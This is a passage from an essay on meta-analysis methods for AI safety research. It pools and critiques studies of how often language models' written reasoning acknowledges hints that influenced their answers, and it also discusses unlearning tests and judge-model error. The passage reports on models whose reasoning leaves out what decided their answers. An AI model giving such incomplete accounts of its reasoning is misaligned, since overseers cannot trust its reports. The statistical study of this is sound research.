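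Eleven of the 12 models acknowledged the hint in more than half of their cases, and the Wilson interval for the share of such models runs from 65% to 99%, so the claim that most models acknowledge the hint more often than not has good support. But only three models exceeded 80%. Seven did under the pipeline classifier, though one of them acknowledged the hint in 80.2% of 580 cases, and a different set of questions could easily have put it below 80%. A count also doesn't show how far a model is likely to be from the reviewer's chosen threshold.

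### One rate for every model

Rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, which makes them awkward to average with the usual formulas. Reviewers often convert them to log-odds, a scale without limits. For a rate p from N cases, the log-odds y and its sampling variance v are:

y = ln[p / (1 − p)]

v = 1 / [N × p × (1 − p)]

A rate of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 27% about −1. The simplest meta-analysis gives each study a weight equal to the inverse of its variance, and takes the weighted average:

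wᵢ = 1 / vᵢ

M = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with a standard error of 1 / √(Σ wᵢ)

M is the *common-effect* mean, often called the fixed-effect mean. These weights minimize M's standard error if every study measures the same quantity.

| Model | Cases | Rate | Log-odds | Standard error | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9% | 2.19 | 0.111 | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 84.9% | 1.73 | 0.101 | 4.9% |
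| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 81.0% | 1.45 | 0.081 | 7.7% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 75.3% | 1.11 | 0.085 | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 1.09 | 0.067 | 11.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.096 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 0.77 | 0.059 | 14.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 62.8% | 0.52 | 0.069 | 10.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 60.9% | 0.44 | 0.076 | 8.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 56.9% | 0.28 | 0.084 | 7.1% |
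| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56.3% | 0.25 | 0.064 | 12.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | −0.42 | 0.083 | 7.3% |

The weights add up to 2,005 and the weighted log-odds to 1,524, so M is 0.760 with a standard error of 0.022. Converting M from log-odds back to a rate gives 68%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 69%.

This is the best estimate of the shared rate if all 12 models have the same one, which they plainly do not. Only Qwen3.5-27B has a rate inside the interval. A standard check compares the spread of the estimates with what sampling error alone would produce:

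Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − M)²

If the models shared one rate, Q would average k − 1, where k is the number of studies, here 11. It is 707.

The interval is so narrow because its formula includes only the sampling error within each model. Hunter and Schmidt (2000), in *Fixed Effects vs. Random Effects Meta-Analysis Models*, calculated how often such intervals contain the true average when the true effects differ. With studies of 100 people and fairly small differences between the true correlations, a nominal 95% interval contained it 83% of the time. With studies of 1,600 people and larger differences, the figure was 15%. Bigger studies make the problem worse because they shrink the only error the formula includes. Adding more studies doesn't help, because the number of studies cancels out of the ratio between the claimed and the actual variance. By the same reasoning, an interval like the one from 67%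 to 69% would contain the average across models about one time in six.

Some statisticians defend the common-effect mean as a description of only the included studies. Hunter and Schmidt reply that researchers almost always want to generalise. Even as a description, the 68% is odd because it averages 12 particular models, weighted by how many of their answers changed and how close their rates are to 50%.

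### Letting the models differ

A *random-effects* meta-analysis assumes that each study has its own true value, and that these values vary around a mean:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the mean across models, uᵢ is the true difference between model i and that mean, and eᵢ is sampling error with variance vᵢ. The differences uᵢ have variance τ² (tau-squared), and analysts usually assume they follow a normal distribution. Their standard deviation, τ, measures the size of the true differences between models.

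The oldest common way to estimate τ², by DerSimonian and Laird, works from Q:

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σ wᵢ − (Σ wᵢ² / Σ wᵢ)]

For the 12 models this gives 0.38. Deeks and colleagues note that other methods perform better, and Cochrane's software now uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML) by default. REML estimates τ² as the value that best fits the observed spread, allowing for the mean being estimated from the same data. It has no simple formula, but when all the sampling errors are small, the result is close to the ordinary variance of the estimates minus their average sampling variance. Here that is 0.512 − 0.007 = 0.505, and REML gives a τ² of 0.50, or a τ of 0.71.

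The new weights include both kinds of variance:

w′ᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

μ = Σ w′ᵢyᵢ / Σ w′ᵢ

The mean is 0.866, which converts back to 70%. This is the rate of the middle model in the assumed distribution. The arithmetic average of the 12 rates is 68.7%.

Reviewers often report heterogeneity as I², the share of the variation between estimates that sampling error does not explain:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

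Here s² is a typical sampling variance, about 0.006, so I² is 99%. τ measures how much the studies differ. People often misread I² that way, but I² also depends on s². If Young had collected only about 50 cases per model, s² would have been larger, and the same differences between models would have given an I² of about 83%.

An ordinary interval for μ treats τ² as if the reviewer knew it exactly. The Hartung-Knapp method allows for that uncertainty by calculating the standard error from the observed spread and by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution:

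SE² = Σ w′ᵢ(yᵢ − μ)² / [(k − 1) × Σ w′ᵢ]

interval = μ ± tₖ₋₁ × SE

With 12 models, the multiplier is 2.20 and the interval runs from 60% to 79%. This interval is about ten times as wide as the common-effect interval, but it is more useful because it estimates the typical rate among models like these.

### Predicting the next model

Suppose a developer is about to deploy a thirteenth model and wants to know how often its reasoning will acknowledge a hint. The interval from 60% to 79% is about the middle of the distribution, and a single model may be far from the middle. The prediction interval adds the spread of the models to the uncertainty in the mean:

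prediction interval = μ ± tₖ₋₁ × √(τ² + SE²)

This gives 0.866 ± 2.20 × √(0.50 + 0.043), or a rate from 32% to 92%. The new model might mention nearly every hint that sways it, or only about a third of them. With the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ², the range would be 36% to 91%.

More data will narrow this range only a little. If researchers tested hundreds of similar models and τ stayed the same, the interval for the mean would shrink almost to a point, but the prediction interval would still run from about 37% to 90%. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) applies this distinction, treating test sets as studies. It calls a difference between two systems "generalisable to new datasets" only if the difference is also significant in a random-effects analysis, and it reports a prediction interval for the next dataset.

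The same statistical model can also replace the earlier counts with estimates for new AI models. It implies that about 87% of similar AI models would acknowledge more than half of their hints and about a quarter would acknowledge more than 80%. These estimates are close to the observed shares of 11 of 12 and three of 12, but they take into account how far each AI model is from the threshold as well as which side it is on.

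Prediction intervals rely heavily on the assumptions that the data follow a normal distribution and that the new case resembles the old ones. All 12 models have open weights, and Young tested them in early 2026 with one set of hints, so the range may be wrong for a closed model or a later generation. Prediction intervals can also be too narrow. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) compared four statistical models for predicting the result of a new study. Forecasts became less accurate as heterogeneity rose, and with all four models, one type of 95% interval contained the new result less than 95% of the time.

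A prediction interval as wide as 32% to 92% is a good reason for a developer to test a new model instead of relying on the average. Young's Sonnet judge labelled all 10,276 cases for $48.99, so labelling 900 answers from one more model would cost less than $5, plus the cost of generating them, and would measure the model's rate to within about 3 points. *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (2026) criticises prediction intervals in general because they can look too vague to act on. That is a serious problem for a doctor choosing a treatment, who can't run a trial on each patient first, but it matters less to a developer who can test the model directly.

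### Changing the classifier

None of these intervals account for possible errors in the Sonnet judge's labels. Repeating the analysis with the pipeline's labels for the same answers changes all the results.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Sonnet judge | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-effect mean | If all the models shared one rate, what would it be? | 68% (67% to 69%) | 75% (74% to 76%) |
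| Random-effects mean | What is the rate of a typical model? | 70% (60% to 79%) | 88% (74% to 95%) |
| τ, in log-odds | How much do the models differ? | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| I² | How much of the variation is not chance? | 99% | More than 99% |
| Prediction interval | What rate might a new, similar model have? | 32% to 92% | 20% to more than 99% |

The pipeline's typical rate of 88% is outside the Sonnet judge's interval of 60% to 79%. Neither interval is wrong, because each covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of cases and models, not from the choice of classifier. Young recommends reporting the range across classifiers, and a meta-analyst could do the same by running the analysis once with each classifier.

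The common-effect mean in the pipeline column is 75%, although the pipeline found acknowledgements in 82.6% of all cases. The mean is lower because a model's weight on the log-odds scale is N × p × (1 − p), which falls sharply as p approaches 100%, so the models that acknowledge hints most reliably get the least weight. Qwen3.5-27B, with 1,308 cases and a rate of 98.9%, gets a weight of 14, while QwQ-32B, with 982 cases and a rate of 66.5%, gets 219. The problem nearly disappears in a random-effects analysis, because τ² is much larger than most of these sampling variances.

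Wide prediction intervals can also hide a change of definition. The 39% that Chen and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1 falls within the interval of 32% to 92%, but that doesn't show that the older study agrees with the newer ones. The interval is for a new model tested under the newer studies' procedure, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% under that procedure.

### More prompts, more weight

Researchers can easily increase a model's weight in a common-effect analysis by running more prompts on it. Suppose a team had collected 61,200 cases from Seed-1.6-Flash instead of 612 and had again found a rate of 39.7%. That model's share of the weight would rise from 7% to 89%. The pooled rate would fall from 68% to 43%, with an interval less than one point wide, even though nobody had learned anything new about the other 11 models.

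The random-effects mean would stay at 70%. The extra cases reduce Seed-1.6-Flash's sampling variance from 0.007 almost to zero, but τ² is 0.50, so the total variance hardly changes. Each of the 12 models has between 8.2% and 8.4% of the weight, however many cases it has. Ulurmak and Kurban make a related distinction when they grade studies, since one study can give strong evidence for an effect but weak evidence that it holds across models.

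Nearly equal weights also make the analysis less sensitive to mistakes in the standard errors. Each model answered the same questions with several hints, so the true standard errors are probably larger than those in the table. Doubling all the standard errors in the table would double the width of the common-effect interval, but the prediction interval would still run from about 32% to 92%.

Equal weights also cause problems when the small studies are the unreliable ones. In the earlier invented example, two small hint tests found a large effect and a much larger test found none. The common-effect estimate was +1.9 points. A random-effects analysis gives the two small studies more than half the weight and estimates +18 points, with a Hartung-Knapp interval from −30 to +66. Deeks and colleagues warn that both methods are problematic when small studies give systematically different results.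 They suggest presenting both analyses or neither, or checking how the result changes when the small studies are excluded.

Random-effects weights also let a team gain influence by testing many closely related models and entering each as a separate study, because the formulas treat every study as independent.

### Three to five studies

Most questions in AI safety have far fewer than 12 comparable results. A reviewer with three studies has to estimate the spread of a distribution from three points. The table shows how uncertain τ is when sampling error is too small to matter.

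| Studies | Multiplier for the interval | 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 0.7 to 1.7 |

The result of a meta-analysis of three studies can depend more on which studies exist than on anything in them. Suppose we had results only for Step-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5, with rates of 75.3%, 74.8% and 73.1%. These rates differ by less than sampling error would predict, so the estimate of τ² is zero. An ordinary interval for the mean and the prediction interval then both run from 73% to 76%. The other nine models all have rates outside that range.

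If the three models had instead been DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Qwen3.5-27B and Seed-1.6-Flash, with rates of 89.9%, 68.3% and 39.7%, the estimate of τ² would have been 1.7. The prediction interval would have run from less than 1% to more than 99%, so it would have excluded almost no possible rate.

Deeks and colleagues don't offer a method that solves this. The ordinary interval ignores the uncertainty in τ² and tends to be too narrow. The Hartung-Knapp interval can be far too wide with two or three studies, and too narrow when the estimate of τ² is zero. Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers who have so few studies to compare the methods and interpret any difference cautiously, and they encourage prediction intervals only with about five or more studies. A test for heterogeneity doesn't solve the problem either, because with few studies it often misses real differences.

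### What priors can add

A Bayesian meta-analysis combines the data with a *prior distribution*, a statement of which values were plausible before the studies. The result is a 95% *credible interval*, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right. Reviewers usually keep the prior for the average effect vague, since mixing trial data with opinion is controversial. A prior for τ² is easier to defend, and Deeks and colleagues find it most useful with fewer than five or ten studies. Medical reviewers can base this prior on data from thousands of earlier Cochrane meta-analyses.

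The three models with rates between 73% and 75% give a prediction interval of 73% to 76% on their own. A reviewer who was certain from other evidence that τ was about 0.71 would instead get an interval of 37% to 94%. That range is much more sensible, but its width comes almost entirely from the other evidence. Three studies will not resolve a disagreement between two reviewers about how much models usually differ. A prior about τ² also cannot correct the errors of a judge model that mislabels answers in every study.

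The choice of prior matters less as studies accumulate. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated Bayesian meta-analysis of how generative AI affects mathematics learning, estimates an average benefit of 0.52 standard deviations, with a credible interval from 0.32 to 0.72. Using other priors changed the estimates little. The study-level τ is 0.42, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.64, so the reviewers still know the average better than the spread. With a τ of that size, true effects in individual studies could range from about −0.3 to 1.3.

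### What meta-regression can explain

Meta-regression tries to explain heterogeneity by predicting each study's result from its characteristics, such as the size of the model or the type of hint:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the characteristic and β₁ is the change in log-odds for each one-unit increase in xᵢ. If the characteristic explains real differences, the remaining τ² will be smaller, and R² is the proportional reduction in τ². Deeks and colleagues repeat the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each characteristic. Young's 12 models would therefore be enough for only one characteristic, which is far too few to separate the effects of nine model families.

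*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) shows how tempting it is to go further and explain why studies differ. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared the persuasiveness of language models and people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, with an I² of 76%. No single characteristic was a significant predictor, but the language model, the style of conversation and the subject together explained 82% of the variance between studies.

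Hölbling and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and acknowledge the small number of studies. In those studies, all the estimates for Claude models came from interactive conversations, and all those for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. No statistical method can therefore separate the effects of model, format and subject in these data. The search ended in May 2025, so the average covers no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

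The choice of studies may have mattered as much. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system that automates meta-analysis, compares a pooled effect of 0.143 from 20 estimates with one of 0.020 from 12, the same two figures that Hölbling and colleagues report. If both effects concern the same question, as the match suggests, different rules for including studies changed the average by about 0.12. The usual check, leaving out one study at a time, would not have revealed this, because the larger estimate stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16.

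Even a well-supported meta-regression compares studies that differ in many ways at once, and a pattern across studies may not hold within any of them. AI researchers can avoid this problem more easily than most doctors, by taking one model, changing only the characteristic of interest and measuring the model again.

### Meta-analyses of machine-learning results

Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, examined programs that classify the sentiment of Twitter posts as, for instance, positive or negative. The studies date from around 2022 and include no large language models, but they have a structure that is common in AI safety: 20 papers reported 195 results, between 2 and 39 each. Treating all 195 as independent would let the longest papers dominate. Rohde and colleagues used a three-level model:

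result = overall mean + difference between studies + difference within the study + sampling error

The average accuracy was 80%, with an interval from 75% to 85%. About 71% of the variation was between studies and 29% within them, leaving almost none for sampling error. The variance estimates imply that a single new result could be anywhere from about 47% to 99%. Results from a paper that tests 20 language models with one judge would also need an analysis that separates these two sources of variation, because any peculiarity of that judge could affect all 20 results.

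The type of algorithm, the language of the posts and the number of categories explained 34% of the variance between studies. Neural networks did best. A larger regression with 29 coefficients explained no more of the variance, and some of its estimates were meaningless. One coefficient had an interval from −16.4 to 15.8 on a scale that runs only from 0 to about 1.6.

Rohde and colleagues are also sceptical of accuracy, the measure they pooled. If 90% of posts are positive, a program can score 90% by calling every post positive, and choosing between two categories is easier than choosing between ten. They chose accuracy because most papers reported it; 77% of the results came without the table of correct and incorrect labels needed for a fairer measure. An average of 80% therefore reflects both how good the programs were and how easy their tests were.

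In an earlier case, the differences between tasks were the main result. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied when models answer more accurately by writing out a chain of thought. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared answers with and without a chain of thought, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points for symbolic reasoning, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. On all other tasks together, accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

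Although Sprague and colleagues call this a meta-analysis, they averaged the results within each paper and category without weighting them by precision. In McKenzie and Brennan's scheme, it is closer to a summary of effect estimates. The finding is convincing because they then ran their own experiments with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On the MMLU exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. The numbers are now dated because they describe models prompted to write out their reasoning, before developers began training models extensively to reason at length. But even in 2024, a single average over all 1,218 comparisons would have been misleading, because it would have understated the gain for mathematics and overstated it for almost everything else.

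### Apples and oranges

Critics have long objected that meta-analysis mixes unlike things. Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues (2009), in *Criticisms of Meta-Analysis*, answer that apples and oranges can both help answer a question about fruit. They agree that an average is misleading if a treatment works well for patients with acute symptoms and not at all for those with chronic ones. When results vary substantially, they write, "the focus should shift from the summary effect to the dispersion itself".

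They illustrate this with an invented drug for stroke patients. Five trials find that it reduces the risk of damage, but less so in healthier patients. The risk ratio averages 0.67, rising from 0.55 in very ill patients to 0.82 in healthier ones. A sixth trial, in relatively healthy patients, finds 0.91, which fits the trend almost perfectly even though it seems to contradict the average.

This reply works well for the 12 models. They really differ, the same judge measured all of them, and a prediction interval from 32% to 92% is a more important finding than an average of 70%. The reply works less well when studies use different definitions. If a reviewer pooled Sonnet labels for some models with pipeline labels for others, τ² would combine differences between models with differences between classifiers, and the resulting interval would not predict a new model's result under either definition.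 Deeks and colleagues similarly note that the average may still be right if differences in method push results up and down about equally, but that there is seldom reason to expect this.

As McKenzie and Brennan argue, switching to a count does not avoid the objection, and the results for the 12 models support their argument. Whether three or seven of the 12 models exceed 80% depends on the choice of classifier just as much as the pooled rates do. The count only leaves out the size of the differences, so readers are less likely to notice that something is wrong. If two definitions are too different to average, a reviewer should report the results separately for each.

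Claims about robust unlearning pose a different problem because they concern the strongest attack. A meta-analysis could reasonably estimate how much knowledge a standard relearning test recovers from an average model, but it can miss the strongest attack. In the earlier example of Method X, one of the ten attacks raised accuracy to 60%. If we treat the ten attacks as studies and ignore sampling error, the prediction interval runs from 4% to 55%. This interval extends far below the 25% expected from guessing, but excludes the 60% that one team had already reached.

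## Shared errors, unpublished results and agreement across designs

The usual formulas for meta-analysis assume that errors in different studies are unrelated. AI safety studies often break this assumption because they reuse the same materials. Chen et al. and Young both took questions from MMLU and GPQA, tested DeepSeek-R1 and used a version of Claude Sonnet as a judge. Much of the research on unlearning relies on TOFU or WMDP. If Claude Sonnet overlooks a certain kind of acknowledgement, every study that uses it as a judge will probably have the same error, and averaging more of those studies will not remove it.

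### Why ten papers may be worth two

Suppose k studies measure the same quantity. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is:

(σ² / k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

If r is zero, this is σ²/k, and every new study adds a full share of information. The *effective number of studies* is how many independent studies would give an equally precise average:

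effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Twelve studies with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 12/6.5, or about 1.8 independent studies.

| Studies | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The correlation r is the share of the error variance that the studies have in common. Suppose 12 studies each have an independent error of about 7 percentage points, and the judge model they all use adds a common error of about the same size. Then r is 0.5. A reviewer who treated the studies as independent would put the standard error of their average at 2.9 points, but the correct figure would be 7.3.

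Estimating r for whole studies is hard because it requires knowing their errors, and therefore the right answers. Researchers can estimate r for judge models by comparing the models' labels with human labels.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge the logical relation between the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% Kohli predicted for independent judges.

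Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the effective number was also about two on a different task, where the judges chose the better of two responses.

Choosing judges from different companies may do little to make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the effective number of independent judges was 1.4. A mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker models had an effective number of 3.8, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. The effective number describes how much the judges' errors overlap, so a reviewer also needs to know how often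 the judges are right.

The evidence on model families is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, found an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found higher correlations within families on one dataset but not on another.

Asking the same judge repeatedly adds even less. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten ratings of each answer from each of seven models. On their main set of questions, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

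Adding more test questions does not solve the problem either. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark's results, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing estimated that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much.

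### How a judge can change an effect

A judge's errors distort a study's results most when they differ between the groups being compared. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. Trained people had originally scored the pupils' essays, and the estimated effect on social studies writing was 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the same essays and kept the statistical analysis unchanged. The estimated effect then ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model.

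All eight estimates were positive and statistically significant, so a vote count would have been unanimous. All eight were also below the human figure. If the human scores were right, averaging the eight estimates would give a precise result that was too low.

Even an accurate labeller can bias an estimate if it makes more mistakes in one group than in the other. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.0, Yang and Wang compared three labellers on the same data. One was right 85% of the time and made random mistakes, and it produced an estimate of 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time but made more mistakes in one group, and they produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. The same could happen in a hint test. If the instruction "mention everything that influenced you" makes a model write more, and the judge misses more acknowledgements in long texts, the study will understate the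 effect of the instruction.

### Statistical remedies for dependent results

One remedy is the three-level model that Rohde and colleagues used, which separates differences between papers from differences within them. *Konstantopoulos (2011)*, a guide to the statistical software package metafor, also suggests grouping results by laboratory or research group, and a reviewer of AI safety studies could group them by judge model. But the reviewer needs several groups to estimate how much they differ. If 20 papers used only two judges in total, the estimate of the variation between judges would be based on just two data points.

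*Robust variance estimation* requires fewer assumptions about how results within a paper are related. For an average, the basic version is:

SE² = Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ)² / (Σ w)²

Here eᵢⱼ is the gap between result i in paper j and the overall average, wᵢⱼ is that result's weight, and Σ w is the total weight. The formula adds the gaps within each paper and then squares the sum. If one paper has four results, each with a weight of 1 and 5 points above the average, it contributes (4 × 5)² = 400 to the sum. Four papers with one such result each would together contribute only 4 × 5² = 100. Errors in the same direction within a paper therefore increase the standard error, even if the reviewer does not know their correlation.

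*Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2021) explains that to choose weights, the reviewer still has to guess the pattern of dependence. A poor guess makes the average less precise but leaves the standard error valid, provided there are enough papers. With few papers, the basic method produces too many false positives. *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2015) offers corrections and says a reviewer may need them even with many studies.

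The method also assumes that different papers have unrelated errors. If every paper uses a judge that overcounts acknowledgements by 10 points, all the results rise by 10 points. Neither a three-level model nor robust variance estimation can detect that error, because the differences between the results stay the same.

Someone has to bring in outside information, such as human labels for a sample of the answers. Zhang and Martinez tried this with labels for 10% of their items. In settings where the judge was at least somewhat informative, the average error in the estimated rate fell from 12.2 points to 2.7. They acknowledge that their sampling method made the improvement look larger than a simple random sample would have.

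### Studies that nobody publishes

A meta-analysis can also be wrong because of studies it does not include. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* describes an extreme case in which journals publish the 5% of studies with false positive results while the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers.

The clearest evidence of selective reporting in machine learning comes from outside AI safety. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research that uses machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

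A comparison in psychology suggests that publication rules can strongly affect how often published results are positive. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a study that found positive results in 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

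Selective publication could bias AI safety findings in either direction. A team looking for hidden reasoning may find a striking failure easier to publish, while a developer may prefer to publish a reassuring result. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that the missing studies would all move the average the same way.

A *funnel plot* is the most common check for missing studies. It shows each study's estimate against its standard error. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average and large ones should cluster near it, forming a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the funnel will be emptier. Egger's test measures this asymmetry.

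Maier, VanderWeele and Mathur (2022), in *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias*, point out that funnel-plot methods such as Egger's test assume that small studies need large effects to get published and that the largest studies always appear. These methods can also mistake real differences between studies for missing studies. In 28 sets of preregistered replications, where publication bias should be minimal, Egger's test indicated bias in nine. The test can also miss real bias. In the simulations in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, it had little power with ten trials, and it reached 50% power only when bias was extreme or there were many studies, such as more than 50.

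The standard error of an acknowledgement rate on the log-odds scale depends on the rate itself. With 900 cases, it is 0.067 at a rate of 50% but 0.111 at a rate of 90%. Young's two models with the highest rates therefore also have the largest standard errors, and the correlation between rate and standard error across all 12 models is about 0.58. A funnel plot of these results would look lopsided even if Young had left nothing out.

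*Selection models* instead estimate how much less likely researchers are to publish some results than others. Suppose 12 published papers compare a new unlearning method with an older one, all with equal precision. Eight find a significant improvement, averaging 12 points, and four find no significant improvement, averaging 2 points. The ordinary average is 8.7 points. If papers without a significant improvement were only a fifth as likely to appear, each published one should count five times:

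(8 × 12 + 20 × 2) / 28 = 4.9 points

A selection model estimates that fraction from the data, so it needs enough studies of each kind. It usually also assumes that the true effects are independent and normally distributed. With five varied studies that share a benchmark, a reviewer has little reason to trust the estimate. Selection models also work better for differences between methods than for single rates, because there is no obvious value to test a rate of 40% against.

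Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, suggests a simpler check for small or varied sets of studies. The reviewer leaves out every study with a significant result in the favoured direction and averages the rest, which gives 2 points in this example. This would be the average if publication favoured significant improvements almost without limit. In a real meta-analysis of 99 trials of spinal tap needles, the risk of headache was 50% lower with one type, and 29% lower even under this worst case. A meta-analysis of cancer drugs failed the same check, but that doesn't show whether a milder bias would overturn its result. The check is impossible if every published study has a significant favourable result.

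### Weak comparisons and self-assessment

A published study can also mislead through its choice of comparison. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports that 93% of 82 articles in McGreivy and Hakim's review claimed that machine learning beat standard methods for fluid equations, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. Unlearning research is open to the same error because the team that proposes a method usually also runs the older methods it is compared with. If the team spends a month tuning its own method and an afternoon tuning RMU, the difference in scores will partly reflect the difference in effort. A meta-analysis of ten such comparisons would give a more precise estimate that still included this bias.

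Developers who test their own models have another reason to make favourable choices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which the companies that decide whether a model is safe enough to release also want to release it quickly. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports from developers with 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously.

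Independent results are often unavailable. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 reported results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts or settings could cause these differences, so they do not prove that developers inflate their scores. But a reviewer who has only the developer's figure cannot tell how much it depends on the developer's choices.

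### What agreement between different designs adds

Repeating a study with the same design can repeat its errors, so researchers may learn more by using several designs. Epidemiologists call this *triangulation*. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2016), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend comparing approaches whose main biases are unrelated and would ideally push the results in opposite directions. The approaches must address the same underlying question, and researchers should state the likely direction of each bias.

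Unlearning is a good case for comparing tests with opposite biases. To test whether a model's parameters still hold a fact, researchers can ask reworded questions or retrain the model on related facts. Reworded questions tend to understate what remains, because the researchers may not find wording that brings out the fact. Retraining tends to overstate it, because the training may teach the model something new. If reworded questions recover the fact, the bias in that test cannot explain the result. If retraining fails to recover it, that is good evidence of removal, because retraining is biased towards finding the fact. If only retraining recovers it, the two tests leave the question open.

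Philosophers discuss a more general claim, the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than the same amount of similar evidence, other things being equal. Likelihood ratios make this idea precise. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds.

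Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model's written reasoning usually leaves out what decided its answers. In a hint test, the model rarely acknowledges the hints. This result has a probability of 80% if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the probability of the hypothesis to 80%.

Suppose a second hint test with the same judge gives the same result. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of this second result, given the first, is 90%. If it is false, the first result was a mistake, and the same judge has perhaps an 80% chance of repeating it. The second likelihood ratio is therefore only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Suppose instead that the researchers replaced the reasoning with filler and found that the answers stayed the same. This test is weaker on its own, since the chance of that result is 60% if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it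 is false. But its errors are unrelated to the judge's, so its likelihood ratio is still 0.6/0.2 = 3 after the first result.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| One hint test | 4 | 80% |
| Two hint tests with the same judge | 4 × 1.125 = 4.5 | 82% |
| One hint test and one intervention | 4 × 3 = 12 | 92% |
| Two hint tests with independent errors | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |

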